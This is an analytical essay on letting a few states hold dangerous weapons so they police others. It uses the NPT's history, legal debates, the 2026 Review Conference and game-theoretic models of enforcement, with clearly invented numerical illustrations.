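# Letting a few actors hold dangerous weapons so that they stop others: the nuclear model of nonproliferation

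## The proposal and the argument behind it

Under the nuclear model of nonproliferation, a small, fixed set of actors may keep a dangerous weapon and everyone else must do without it. The existing example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. The treaty allows five states to have nuclear weapons, and all its other members have promised not to acquire them. Some writers on arms control want to control other weapons technologies the same way. They argue that a state with a weapon others lack loses that advantage when the weapon spreads, so it has a reason to stop the spread and to pay for the effort.

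A regime of this kind is a licensed-few model. Its rules allow some actors, the authorised possessors, to keep the weapon and forbid others, the excluded states, from acquiring it.

Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, gives a compact version of the proposal for lethal autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without a human operator. Eight years of talks in Geneva had produced almost no agreement on them. Trager argued that "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful", and he expected some powerful states neither to give these weapons up nor to accept the intrusive inspections that a ban would need. He therefore saw a case for authorising a few actors to develop and even stockpile them, since those actors would then have an incentive to uphold the rules against everyone else. States that stayed out would receive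 security guarantees, promises by a stronger state to defend a weaker one. He also sketched a variant in which the ban covers only the cruder versions that many actors could build. The few states able to make the advanced kind would keep their special status by refusing to share it and by policing the rest.

### Nonproliferation and disarmament

Nonproliferation means stopping a weapon from spreading to actors that do not have it, while disarmament means reducing or abolishing the weapons of those that do. One can succeed while the other fails, as happened with nuclear weapons. Carl Robichaud, who runs a grant programme on nuclear risk, notes in the magazine Asterisk that President Kennedy warned in 1963 of 15 to 25 nuclear-capable states by the 1970s, and that only nine countries have the bomb today. Yet when the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union were still aiming some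 57,000 nuclear weapons at each other.

The licensed-few model is a theory of nonproliferation only, and it gives the possessors no reason to disarm. The two aims are in some tension, because disarmament would take away the privilege that is supposed to make possessors willing to police others.

### Four ways to govern a dangerous weapon

Governments could let the weapon spread and rely on defences, or on fear of retaliation, to keep the peace. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz favoured relying on retaliation for nuclear weapons. As Maddux and Macdonald (2017) recall in *Article Review Forum 68*, he held that "more may be better" because states that face nuclear retaliation grow cautious. Letting a weapon spread looks much worse if the weapon is offence-dominant, meaning much cheaper to attack with than to defend against. Felix Choussat argues in the online essay *Would concentration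 of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* that a defender has to cover every line of attack, while an attacker can pick the weakest. Releasing two pandemics costs far less than preparing for two, and missile interceptors worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be useless against a bomb in a shipping container. Choussat does not expect deterrence to make up for weak defences, since it breaks down as the number of armed actors grows.

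One reader of the essay drew the opposite conclusion. The reader argued that ordinary people won political power only when firearms let a peasant kill a knight, and that a world in which only a few can threaten others will be a world of abuse. Who is right depends largely on how much harm a small group could do. The reader assumes that it could hurt the strongest actors without defeating them, and regards that as healthy. Choussat is thinking of weapons that could destroy everyone, and the peasant's gun is a poor comparison for those.

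A total ban, under which nobody may hold the weapon, avoids both unrestricted possession and special rights for a few. Trager grants that bans can be useful even when some states break them, but he doubts whether powerful states will sign. In a letter printed in *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2022), he argues that major powers generally do not give up militarily important technologies that they cannot replace. He adds that they tend to accept only light inspection, and to trust it only where a missed violation would do them little harm. If he is right, total bans suit weapons that powerful states can do without.

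An international body could instead hold a monopoly. Bernard Baruch presented this proposal to the United Nations on behalf of the United States on 14 June 1946, in the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, license and inspect the rest, and be the only body allowed to research atomic explosives. No great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would dispose of its bombs, but only once the controls worked. The Soviet Union responded with a proposal to outlaw atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, quoted in a telegram from Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet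 Union and Poland abstained. The plan then failed because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet proposal, wrote forty years later that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb.

The licensed-few model requires less of powerful actors than a ban or a world authority does, which is its main political attraction. It can also coexist with a ban. GovAI's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Need to be Regulated* suggests pairing the two for autonomous weapons, much as a treaty banning nuclear weapons now exists alongside the NPT. Trager himself describes nonproliferation as neither simple nor ideal, and accepts that it might not work.

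### The argument, premise by premise

The claim that possessors will police the regime rests on five premises.

1. Possession brings an exclusivity benefit, an advantage that a possessor has because others lack the weapon.
2. Each newcomer reduces that benefit.
3. Possessors will therefore pay to keep others out, as long as what they save exceeds what they spend.
4. A small group of possessors can agree on enforcement and share its cost.
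5. Excluded states accept the rule because it excludes their rivals too.

American policy offers some support for the first two. A 2025 article in War on the Rocks, a journal of security commentary, states them almost outright when it says that the spread of nuclear weapons to allies and adversaries alike "dilutes the privileges of power" that the United States enjoys. Even an ally with its own bomb depends less on its protector and may listen to it less. In *Strategies of Inhibition*, the historian Gavin (2015) attributes seventy years of American effort against the spread of the bomb to two motives, freedom of action and protection from nuclear attack. Only freedom of action is strictly an exclusivity benefit, because a state with no nuclear weapons wants protection from attack just as much.

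States with nuclear weapons can try to keep others from getting them in many ways. Dalton (2026) lists institutions, stronger alliances and domestic laws among the American measures, and judges the whole effort remarkably effective. The United States took many of these measures in cooperation with the Soviet Union. States can also go to war. A task force report from Harvard's Belfer Center describes how Israel and the United States used force against Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025.

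The fourth premise comes from the economics of collective action. When someone stops a newcomer, every possessor keeps its advantage, even those that did nothing, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) explains why this problem is smaller in small groups. If two large firms would gain equally from a subsidy, each has some reason to lobby for it on its own, and each affects the other enough to make bargaining worthwhile. In a group of ten identical members, each gets a tenth of the benefit of its own effort, and in a group of a million, each gets a millionth. Where members differ in size, the one with the most at stake makes most of the effort and the smaller ones benefit without contributing, which Olson calls the "exploitation of the great by the small".

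Two superpowers are in nearly the same position as Olson's two firms. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Maddux and Macdonald review, argue that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded against the spread of the bomb both to share the burden of enforcement and to keep either from exploiting the other's restraint. The premise is weaker when several powers compete. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, an article in *International Security*, finds that fewer countries can get what a weapons programme needs when the suppliers of nuclear technology act as a cartel, and predicts that suppliers will find it harder to cooperate as great-power competition grows. In January 2026 the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* said that such competition was already eroding the system.

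In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier (2008) treats the spread of nuclear weapons among the excluded states as many prisoner's dilemmas between local rivals. Each rival is best off if it alone has the weapon and worst off if only the other does, so both arm, although both would prefer that neither had it. An outside power that can hold both back, with some mix of threats and bribes, gives them the outcome they prefer to both arming but could not reach alone. Coe and Vaynman likewise argue that most states joined the nuclear regime willingly, because they preferred it to a world full of nuclear powers, and that the superpowers had to coerce only a few.

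This reasoning applies only to a state whose rival is also excluded. A state whose rival is an authorised possessor has good reason to refuse unless it receives an adequate security guarantee. India, for example, borders China, an authorised possessor, and never joined the NPT.

### An illustration with invented numbers

This example is the author's own, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that having a weapon most others lack gives a total advantage of 120 units, which the possessors share equally. With *n* possessors, each has 120/*n*. A newcomer cuts each share to 120/(*n*+1), so each existing possessor loses 120/(*n*(*n*+1)). Together they lose 120/(*n*+1), which is exactly the newcomer's share. Suppose also that stopping one newcomer uses up 9 units.

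| Possessors | Share of each | Share after one newcomer | Loss to each | Loss to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 24 | 6 | 24 |
| 10 | 12 | 10.9 | 1.1 | 10.9 |
| 13 | 9.2 | 8.6 | 0.7 | 8.6 |

With three possessors, any one of them would pay the 9 alone to avoid losing 10. With ten, none would pay it alone, since each stands to lose only about 1.1. Together the ten stand to lose 10.9, so they would still gain by splitting the payment at 0.9 each. If one possessor doesn't contribute, the other nine pay 1 each and still come out slightly ahead. If two don't, each of the remaining eight would pay more than it stands to lose and would do better to let the newcomer in. With thirteen possessors, stopping the newcomer is not worth 9 even if all of them contribute.

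The same sums give two less obvious results. First, one failure makes another more likely. Once there is a fourth possessor, each of the four would lose only 6 if a fifth joined them, so none would act alone to stop it. Second, the regime depends on how many states want the weapon. If eleven determined states sought it at once, the original three would together lose 99 by stopping them all, but only about 94 by admitting them. The possessors' incentives can therefore sustain the regime only if most states choose not to seek the weapon, which makes the fifth premise as important as the third.

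The example builds in Olson's result by treating the advantage as a fixed amount that possessors divide. *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) models groups that compete for a prize, part of which members must divide and part of which all of them enjoy in full. Larger groups are more likely to win if enough of the prize is of the second kind. The same holds even for a fully divided prize if the burden of effort on each member rises at least as fast as the square of the effort, because many members each doing a little then bear a smaller total burden than a few doing a lot. So a small club is the better enforcer only where possessors divide the benefit and where extra effort does not become much more burdensome as they do more of it.

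The example's largest omission is fear of attack. Safety from attack doesn't shrink as more states share it, and states without nuclear weapons want that safety too. Robichaud notes that all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed a treaty keeping nuclear weapons out of their region, and that 140 states have volunteered for stricter international inspections. If fear is the main reason states support nonproliferation, a regime may not need privileged possessors to supply the motive for enforcement, though it may still need their strength.

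The example also treats every newcomer as equally unwelcome. In reality, a state that has the weapons may gain more from arming an ally than it loses by letting one more state have them. In a review that Maddux and Macdonald include, the historian Leopoldo Nuti writes that the Eisenhower administration began sharing some of its nuclear technology within NATO after the crises of 1956 and 1957 to hold the alliance together. The French general Pierre Gallois went further and suggested that Washington encourage its European allies to get the bomb.

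Finally, the possessors may use the weapon. The figure of 120 includes only the weapon's value to those who hold it, not the danger to everyone else, which would remain even if exclusion were perfect. Trager calculates that with a 1 percent risk each year, the chance of destruction over a thousand years is above 99.99 percent. At the same rate, the chance over a century is about 63 percent.

### What to ask of each weapon

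The premises can hold for one weapon and fail for another, and five questions help to tell where they do.

The NPT uses a cut-off date to decide who counts as an authorised possessor. An actor must have demonstrated the weapon by that date. Jonathan Hunt's history *The Nuclear Club* (2022) describes a club that closed to new entrants on New Year's Day 1967, with the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China as members. A cut-off date is easy to apply, but it rewards actors who rush to develop the weapon in time.

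The excluded states may receive protection, civilian technology, a promise that the possessors will disarm, or only the knowledge that their neighbours are bound by the same ban. The less they receive, the more of them the possessors will have to coerce.

The argument for letting a few actors hold dangerous weapons depends on those actors doing much of the work of stopping others, and doing so because they hold the weapons. If an international inspectorate or the excluded states do most of the enforcement, some other motive explains it.

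Proliferation is harder to prevent when a weapon is cheap to make, because more actors can try to build it and each is harder to stop. Nuclear weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and Robichaud considers the plants that produce them the natural place to monitor. By contrast, the software of an autonomous weapon spreads by copying, as Trager says.

The actors allowed to hold the weapon also pose a danger, because they may use it, lose control of it, or use their monopoly to dominate everyone who agreed to go without.

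## The nuclear treaty: five recognised possessors and what the others were promised

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the core of the NPT when they agreed on little else. Both had refused from the start to give nuclear weapons to states that lacked them. Selezneva (2025) recounts in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* that this restraint was weakening by about 1960. The Soviet Union had promised to help China get a bomb, and the United States was considering sharing nuclear weapons with its NATO allies.

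West Germany worried Moscow most. The United States had proposed a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and run by mixed crews that would include Germans. Washington eventually dropped the plan, and Moscow accepted the American bombs already stationed in allied countries. According to an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2020), the negotiating record shows that Soviet officials did so because the bargain kept nuclear weapons out of German hands. The Soviet Union would presumably have feared a German bomb at least as much if it had had none of its own, so its motive seems to have been fear of attack more than a wish to protect the advantage of being one of the few nuclear powers.

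The eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva spent most of its time on the treaty from July 1965 to April 1968, according to *The Nonproliferation Treaty* (2009). States with nuclear weapons wrote the early drafts, which dealt only with nonproliferation. Once the other states joined the talks, they secured clauses on civilian nuclear energy and disarmament, according to a book review published by the Arms Control Association. The international lawyer Roscini (2015) writes in *On Certain Legal Issues Arising from Article VI of the Treaty* that the nuclear powers resisted the disarmament clause. A number of other governments accepted its final wording without enthusiasm because the superpowers would agree to nothing stronger.

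The superpowers presented a joint draft on 11 March 1968. A declassified American history of the talks, released by the State Department (2018), has a chapter on nine "problem countries", among them India, Israel, Japan and West Germany. The UN General Assembly endorsed the text on 12 June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, as recorded in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lists India, Brazil and, more surprisingly, France among the abstainers, though the treaty would allow France to keep its bombs. France and China joined only in 1992, so for more than twenty years two of the five authorised possessors were outside the regime that their privilege was supposed to make them defend.

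### What each side undertook

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, publishes the full text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any state without nuclear weapons make or acquire them. NATO members argue that American bombs on allied soil comply with the treaty because the United States keeps control of them. Under Article II, the other parties promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them.

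The treaty does not oblige the five recognised nuclear states to stop others from acquiring nuclear weapons. They must not spread the weapons themselves, but they have not undertaken to punish a state that builds one or to fund prevention. If possessing nuclear weapons leads them to police the regime, it is only because doing so serves their interests.

The treaty assigns routine checking to an international inspectorate, the IAEA. Under Article III, states without nuclear weapons must accept its safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The five have no such duty at home, but every member must require safeguards when it exports nuclear material or specialised equipment for peaceful use to a state without nuclear weapons.

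Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and all members undertake to share equipment, materials and knowledge as fully as possible. This was part of what the excluded states received in return, but it makes the rest of the treaty harder to enforce. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs, so a state can come close to a weapon while exercising its Article IV right.

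Article VI commits all members, including the five, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on an early end to the nuclear arms race, nuclear disarmament, and a treaty on general and complete disarmament. It sets no deadline for completing any of these.

Article IX(3) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature. China, the last of the five to test, had done so in October 1964. India first tested in 1974 and could now join only by giving up its weapons, as South Africa did before it joined in 1991. Changing the definition would require an amendment, which under Article VIII every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty must approve. China can therefore veto the admission of its rival India as a sixth nuclear-weapon state.

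A member may leave under Article X on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other members and the Security Council, but does not need their consent. North Korea claims to have left more than two decades ago. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reports that other members do not accept the withdrawal as valid. North Korea still has nuclear weapons despite their objection.

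### Does the treaty authorise the five arsenals?

Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, told Parliament in February 2007 that the NPT "gives Britain the right to possess nuclear weapons". He was answering a question about Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA. As Johnson (2007) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, ElBaradei had said that Britain's plan to renew its Trident nuclear submarines made it hard to tell everyone else that nuclear deterrents were no good for them. The UK government's fact sheet *The Future of the United Kingdom's Nuclear Deterrent* worded the claim a little more carefully, describing Britain as a recognised nuclear-weapon state under the NPT and British possession as "therefore entirely lawful".

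In *Signs of the Times*, her editorial on the Trident vote, the disarmament campaigner Rebecca Johnson called Blair's claim a misrepresentation of the treaty (Johnson 2007). She seems to be right about the wording. The treaty refers to an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy but to no such right to weapons. The definition of a nuclear-weapon state in Article IX(3) opens with "For the purposes of this Treaty" and sorts the members into two groups with different duties.

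Britain can reach its conclusion without a grant of rights, though. International lawyers often rely on the *Lotus* principle, under which a state may do whatever the law does not prohibit. The ban in Article II applies only to members without nuclear weapons, so the NPT leaves the five as free to possess them as they were before. India, Pakistan and Israel do not breach the NPT by having the bomb, because they never joined. The five are the only states that can belong to the treaty and keep their weapons, which is a narrower privilege than the word "licensed" suggests.

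Article VI determines how temporary that privilege was meant to be. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, read the article as an obligation to achieve nuclear disarmament by negotiating in good faith. Roscini thinks the court went too far. He argues that the ordinary meaning of "pursue negotiations" does not include success, and that no state can conclude a treaty on its own. The drafters also knew how to require a finished agreement when they wanted one, since Article III obliges members to conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA.

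Even on Roscini's narrower reading, a state breaks its duty if it stalls abnormally, ends talks without justification, or refuses ever to consider changing its position. He accepts that cuts in arsenals count as compliance if they are a first step towards disarmament, but not if the nuclear powers use them to put disarmament off indefinitely. The Marshall Islands tried to have the question settled in 2014 by bringing cases against nuclear-armed states. The court took up those against Britain, India and Pakistan, but in 2016 it dismissed all three for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on what Article VI requires.

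Lawyers also disagree about how much weight disarmament has in the treaty. At a discussion hosted by Carnegie (2011), the legal scholar Daniel Joyner argued that nonproliferation, disarmament and peaceful energy are linked and presumptively equal. Christopher Ford, a former American official, answered that the treaty's original mandate shows nonproliferation is its core. If Ford is right, the NPT is quite close to a regime that licenses a few states to hold nuclear weapons, with some concessions attached. On Joyner's view, it is a bargain in which five states keep their weapons while they negotiate to give them up.

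In practice the five are authorised possessors, but nobody formally gave them a permanent right to keep nuclear weapons. If a new regime modelled on this one openly granted a few actors permanent rights, excluded states would have to accept more than they agreed to in 1968.

### The extension of 1995

The NPT was due to run for 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The excluded states could then ask what the five had done about disarmament and set their conditions for continuing. On 11 May 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote.

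The members also adopted principles and objectives with the extension, including a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996 and systematic efforts to reduce arsenals. They strengthened the reviews they hold every five years. A separate resolution, described by America's Best History, called for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

The five have kept these promises only in part. Governments finished negotiating the test ban treaty on time, but it is not in force, and the United States and China are among the states that have not ratified it. The Middle East zone does not exist. In 2000 the members agreed on thirteen practical steps towards disarmament, but the United States later withdrew its support for them.

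In *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013), Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka argue that the states without nuclear weapons wasted their best opportunity to bargain with the nuclear powers when the treaty came up for extension. The Cold War had ended, so the nuclear powers could no longer use it to justify keeping their full arsenals. The other members could have threatened to let the treaty lapse, or renewed it for a limited time. Supporters of indefinite extension reasonably feared instability without the treaty, since a state that let it expire to punish the five would also have released its own neighbours from their promises. The excluded states' interest in restraining one another therefore weakened their bargaining position against the five. Each can still withdraw alone under Article X, but they no longer have a fixed date on which to bargain together.

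### The complaint and the reply

Nine states had nuclear weapons in November 2026, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026): the five recognised possessors, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the world total at about 12,200 warheads in January 2025, of which the United States and Russia held almost nine in ten. The treaty has a respectable record as a limit on new possessors. Only five more states have built the bomb since it was signed, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), and one of them, South Africa, has given up its weapons.

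Excluded states object both to the inequality itself and to the failure to end it. India has made the first objection most insistently. After its nuclear tests of May 1998, Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to the prime minister and later foreign minister, published an article in *Foreign Affairs* called "Against Nuclear Apartheid". He asked why the bomb should make five states more secure and yet be dangerous in Indian hands. He used the word "apartheid" to charge that the treaty sorts states by a fixed status that good conduct cannot change. The charge is accurate about the cut-off date, since a state that first tested in 1968 can never qualify, however responsibly it behaves, and recklessness would not have disqualified one that tested in 1966.

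Charles de Gaulle made much the same complaint as president of France, although France would be one of the five. In a passage quoted in *Aims, Limitations and Achievements*, he agreed that it would be dangerous for more and more countries to make nuclear weapons, but he thought it far more important for the countries that already had them to destroy them. In his view, a treaty that left those countries free to build more only strengthened the monopolies of the great powers and was not disarmament.

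The British fact sheet is typical of the possessors' replies. It points out that Article VI sets no timetable and does not forbid a state to maintain or renew its weapons. It also says that Britain has reduced its arsenal, stopped making fissile material for weapons, and tested nothing since 1991, and that it would disarm completely as part of a multilateral process once the security conditions were right. The legal points are sound, but Britain's record now supports the argument less well, because in 2021 the government raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads, having earlier planned to cut it to 180.

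Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who had run nonproliferation policy under President Carter, defended unequal possession on moral grounds in *Nuclear Ethics* (1986). In Craig and Ruzicka's summary, he argued that it can be acceptable if the possessors keep the weapons only for self-defence, take special care to lower the risk of use, respect other states' independence, and work to rely on the weapons less. He also thought that spreading the bomb more evenly, or trying to abolish it in the world as it was, would make nuclear war more likely.

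Nye's defence is a better answer to Singh's question than the legal one, because it explains why excluded states might gain from a rule that treats them unequally. It is also conditional, since a possessor fails his test if it expands its arsenal or invades a neighbour while making nuclear threats. The NPT has no procedure for taking away that possessor's status.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The treaty's members met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 for its eleventh review and failed to agree on a final document. According to Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, this was the first time three reviews in a row had ended without one.

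The immediate obstacle was a clause declaring that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026) that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the drafters had removed a condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no possible compromise and decided not to put the document forward, so no delegation had to block it in public.

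In 2015 the United States had blocked agreement because of a dispute over a conference on the Middle East zone, one of the promises of 1995. In 2022 Russia had objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant that its troops occupied. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes each of the three failures to a single regional quarrel and concludes that review conferences should not concentrate on regional issues. Following this advice would remove the immediate cause of failure. But Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised possessors for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament, and the drafting history supports this.

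Successive drafts shrank from thirteen pages to eight. Flatoff and Kimball describe the five working together, despite their quarrels, to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the passages that were removed or weakened: criticism of the expansion and modernisation of arsenals, promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, which had expired in February. The drafters also removed the principle that the indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession, which summed up the excluded states' side of the legal dispute over "licensed". Supporters of the test ban treaty kept their language in, despite American attempts to delete it.

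On Article VI, the possessors mostly blamed one another. The American delegate, Christopher Yeaw, criticised China's build-up and said that all five had responsibilities under the article, which was why Washington wanted talks among all of them. China's Sun Xiaobo replied that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its special responsibility onto others. Iran called the refusal of the United States, Britain and France to eliminate their arsenals a manifest violation. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, told the nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to expect others to keep their nonproliferation promises while neglecting disarmament themselves. Kimball (2026), the director of the Arms Control Association, wrote in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that governments still voiced strong support for the treaty as a whole but had followed through only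 weakly.

If the argument for letting a few states hold nuclear weapons is right, those states should cooperate to keep others from getting them. At the New York conference, they cooperated best in protecting their own freedom of action and were divided on proliferation. The drafters dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected, to the dismay of Japan and South Korea. Possessors united against proliferation should have agreed on that paragraph easily, though a conference text is a poor measure of enforcement, which happens mainly through sanctions, security guarantees and occasionally air strikes.

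The treaty remains in force for 191 members, and inspectors can do their work without a conference document. Some diplomats had argued before the conference that a review could succeed without such a document. Elbahtimy considers this view a comforting mistake, because a treaty's strength also depends on whether its members continue to accept it. He noticed that by the end many traditional supporters hardly cared whether the weakened draft passed. The next review is due in 2031.

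### A ban for everyone

Many excluded states have backed a total ban. A UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, and it came into force in 2021. It forbids all its members to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, with no exception for states that had them before a certain date. The treaty has 101 signatories and members, according to a campaigners' message reposted in nuclear-news' *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

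The nuclear ban treaty's members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and, unlike the NPT's members, agreed on a declaration. Agreement was easier because no state with nuclear weapons took part. The members rejected nuclear deterrence as a "fallacy" and called on all other states to join, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also adopted nine decisions and agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but left its long-term funding open, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

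The ban has not removed a warhead, and it cannot do so directly because a treaty binds only those who join it. It shows that many excluded states want more than the NPT gave them. It also suggests that they oppose proliferation for reasons of their own, since they have no privileged position as possessors to protect. According to Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* ("From the prohibition of nuclear weapons to their abolition"), their declaration lists the spread of talk that normalises proliferation among its alarming developments.

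### The danger from the permitted arsenals

Stopping more states from getting nuclear weapons does nothing about the weapons that other states already have. As Craig and Ruzicka remark, the existing arsenals threatened a more apocalyptic war than new ones did, and many of the NPT's founders understood this.

Accidents have nearly started such a war. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and rang the signal for take-off. Pilots of nuclear-armed interceptors were heading for the runway when an officer drove out and stopped them. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged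 it a false alarm.

Both incidents happened in countries that the NPT recognised, then or later, as nuclear-weapon states. The treaty's cut-off date selected states for having tested early, regardless of how safely they kept their weapons. The 2026 conference did little to address safety. Its first draft referred to keeping nuclear weapons under human control, but the later text did not. InDepthNews (2026) reports that language on artificial intelligence in nuclear command systems was also removed, after only Russia opposed it.

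Possessors can also fight each other deliberately. Soviet and Chinese troops did so on their border in 1969, when both states had the bomb. India and Pakistan fought in the mountains around Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons.

Such clashes did not especially alarm Kenneth Waltz, who expected the fear of retaliation to keep new possessors cautious. He argued that even a small surviving force can destroy several cities, so any leader, however ruthless, can see how much a major war would destroy. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who debated Waltz in a book they published together, answered that arsenals are run by military organisations, not leaders alone, and that these organisations follow routines, hide mistakes, and sometimes favour striking first. Sagan had studied the American near-accidents, including the one at Duluth, and he expected new possessors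 with less money and weaker civilian control to have more of them. The two men also disagreed about Kargil, which Sagan saw as a war the bomb had failed to prevent and Waltz saw as a war the bomb had kept small.

The evidence cannot settle whether Waltz or Sagan is right, because either deterrence or luck could explain why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But neither argument fits easily with letting only five states keep nuclear weapons permanently. If Waltz is right, excluding stable states makes the world more dangerous. Sagan's worries about organisations apply to the American arsenal he studied, so they are a reason to shrink existing arsenals as well as to prevent new ones.

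A defender of the NPT's division has to believe that the existing arsenals are tolerable and a tenth would not be. Counting the pairs of states that could fight a nuclear war gives this some support. Five possessors make 10 pairs, nine make 36, and a tenth possessor would add nine more, as well as another organisation that could have an accident. The pairs are not equally dangerous, and the one between Britain and France adds very little risk. By the same count, eight pairs would disappear if one of the nine gave up its weapons.

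## Did possession make the nuclear powers enforce nonproliferation?

The United States and the Soviet Union did far more to stop the spread of nuclear weapons than the NPT required of them. They protected some states, threatened others and restricted what their own allies could export. Supporters of the licensed-few model think the two countries did this because they had the bomb and wanted few others to have it. If so, they should have kept up the effort when it became expensive, and states without the bomb should have done much less.

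### What it takes to make a state join

Verdier models the nonproliferation regime as a set of contracts. The nuclear powers act as a cartel and compensate every other state for giving up its freedom to build a bomb. Each of those states is in a prisoner's dilemma with one local rival. The intensity of the rivalry is *z*, and building the weapon costs *c*. A state gains *z* − *c* if it alone arms, and loses *z* if only its rival does. Each loses *c* if both arm, and nothing if neither does.

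The cartel offers a reward *a* for joining and threatens a penalty *d* for staying out. Take a state whose rival is arming. If it joins and keeps its word, it ends up with −*z* + *a*. If it stays out and arms too, it ends up with −*c* − *d*. It joins if −*z* + *a* is at least −*c* − *d*, which rearranges to

*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*

A state whose rival has joined compares *a* with *z* − *c* − *d*, so it faces the same condition. Only the sum of the reward and the penalty matters, so a cartel that threatens a larger penalty can offer a smaller reward.

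To see how this sorts states into groups, suppose (the numbers are invented) that the weapon costs 2 and the treaty by itself provides a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1.

| Rivalry *z* | Sum needed (*z* − 2) | Sum the treaty provides | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2 | nothing |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 16 |

The state with *z* = 1 would not build a bomb even if nobody asked it to refrain, since it would lose 2 to gain 1. It joins willingly and gets a reward it did not need. Verdier's examples include Mexico, Peru and Senegal, which joined early and gained access to American fuel for research reactors.

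With *z* = 5, the treaty's terms fall slightly short, and a superpower can make up the difference with a separate deal. For example, when South Korea arranged to buy a French plant for separating plutonium, the United States threatened to stop deliveries to a reactor under construction and promised to keep its forces in the country, and the purchase fell through.

With *z* = 20, the gap is 16. If the cartel values one more unarmed state at 10, it does better to leave this state out and impose the penalty, which must be real to persuade other states. Verdier's holdouts are India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which joined and then left. India would join only if the nuclear powers disarmed. Verdier argues that they could not do so without weakening the guarantees that kept other states from arming.

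It makes sense for the cartel to use the treaty for the easy cases and bargain individually with the harder ones. A treaty offers every state the same terms, so one generous enough to replace the separate deals would give more than necessary to the many states that need little or nothing. Separate deals avoid that waste but take more negotiating.

A state can also join and cheat. Let *q* be the chance that inspectors miss the violation and *s* the punishment if they catch it. The state stays honest if *a* + *s* is at least (*z* − *c*)/(1 − *q*). For the state with *z* = 5, the required *a* + *s* rises from 3 with perfect inspection to 6 if inspectors miss half of all violations and 30 if they miss nine in ten.

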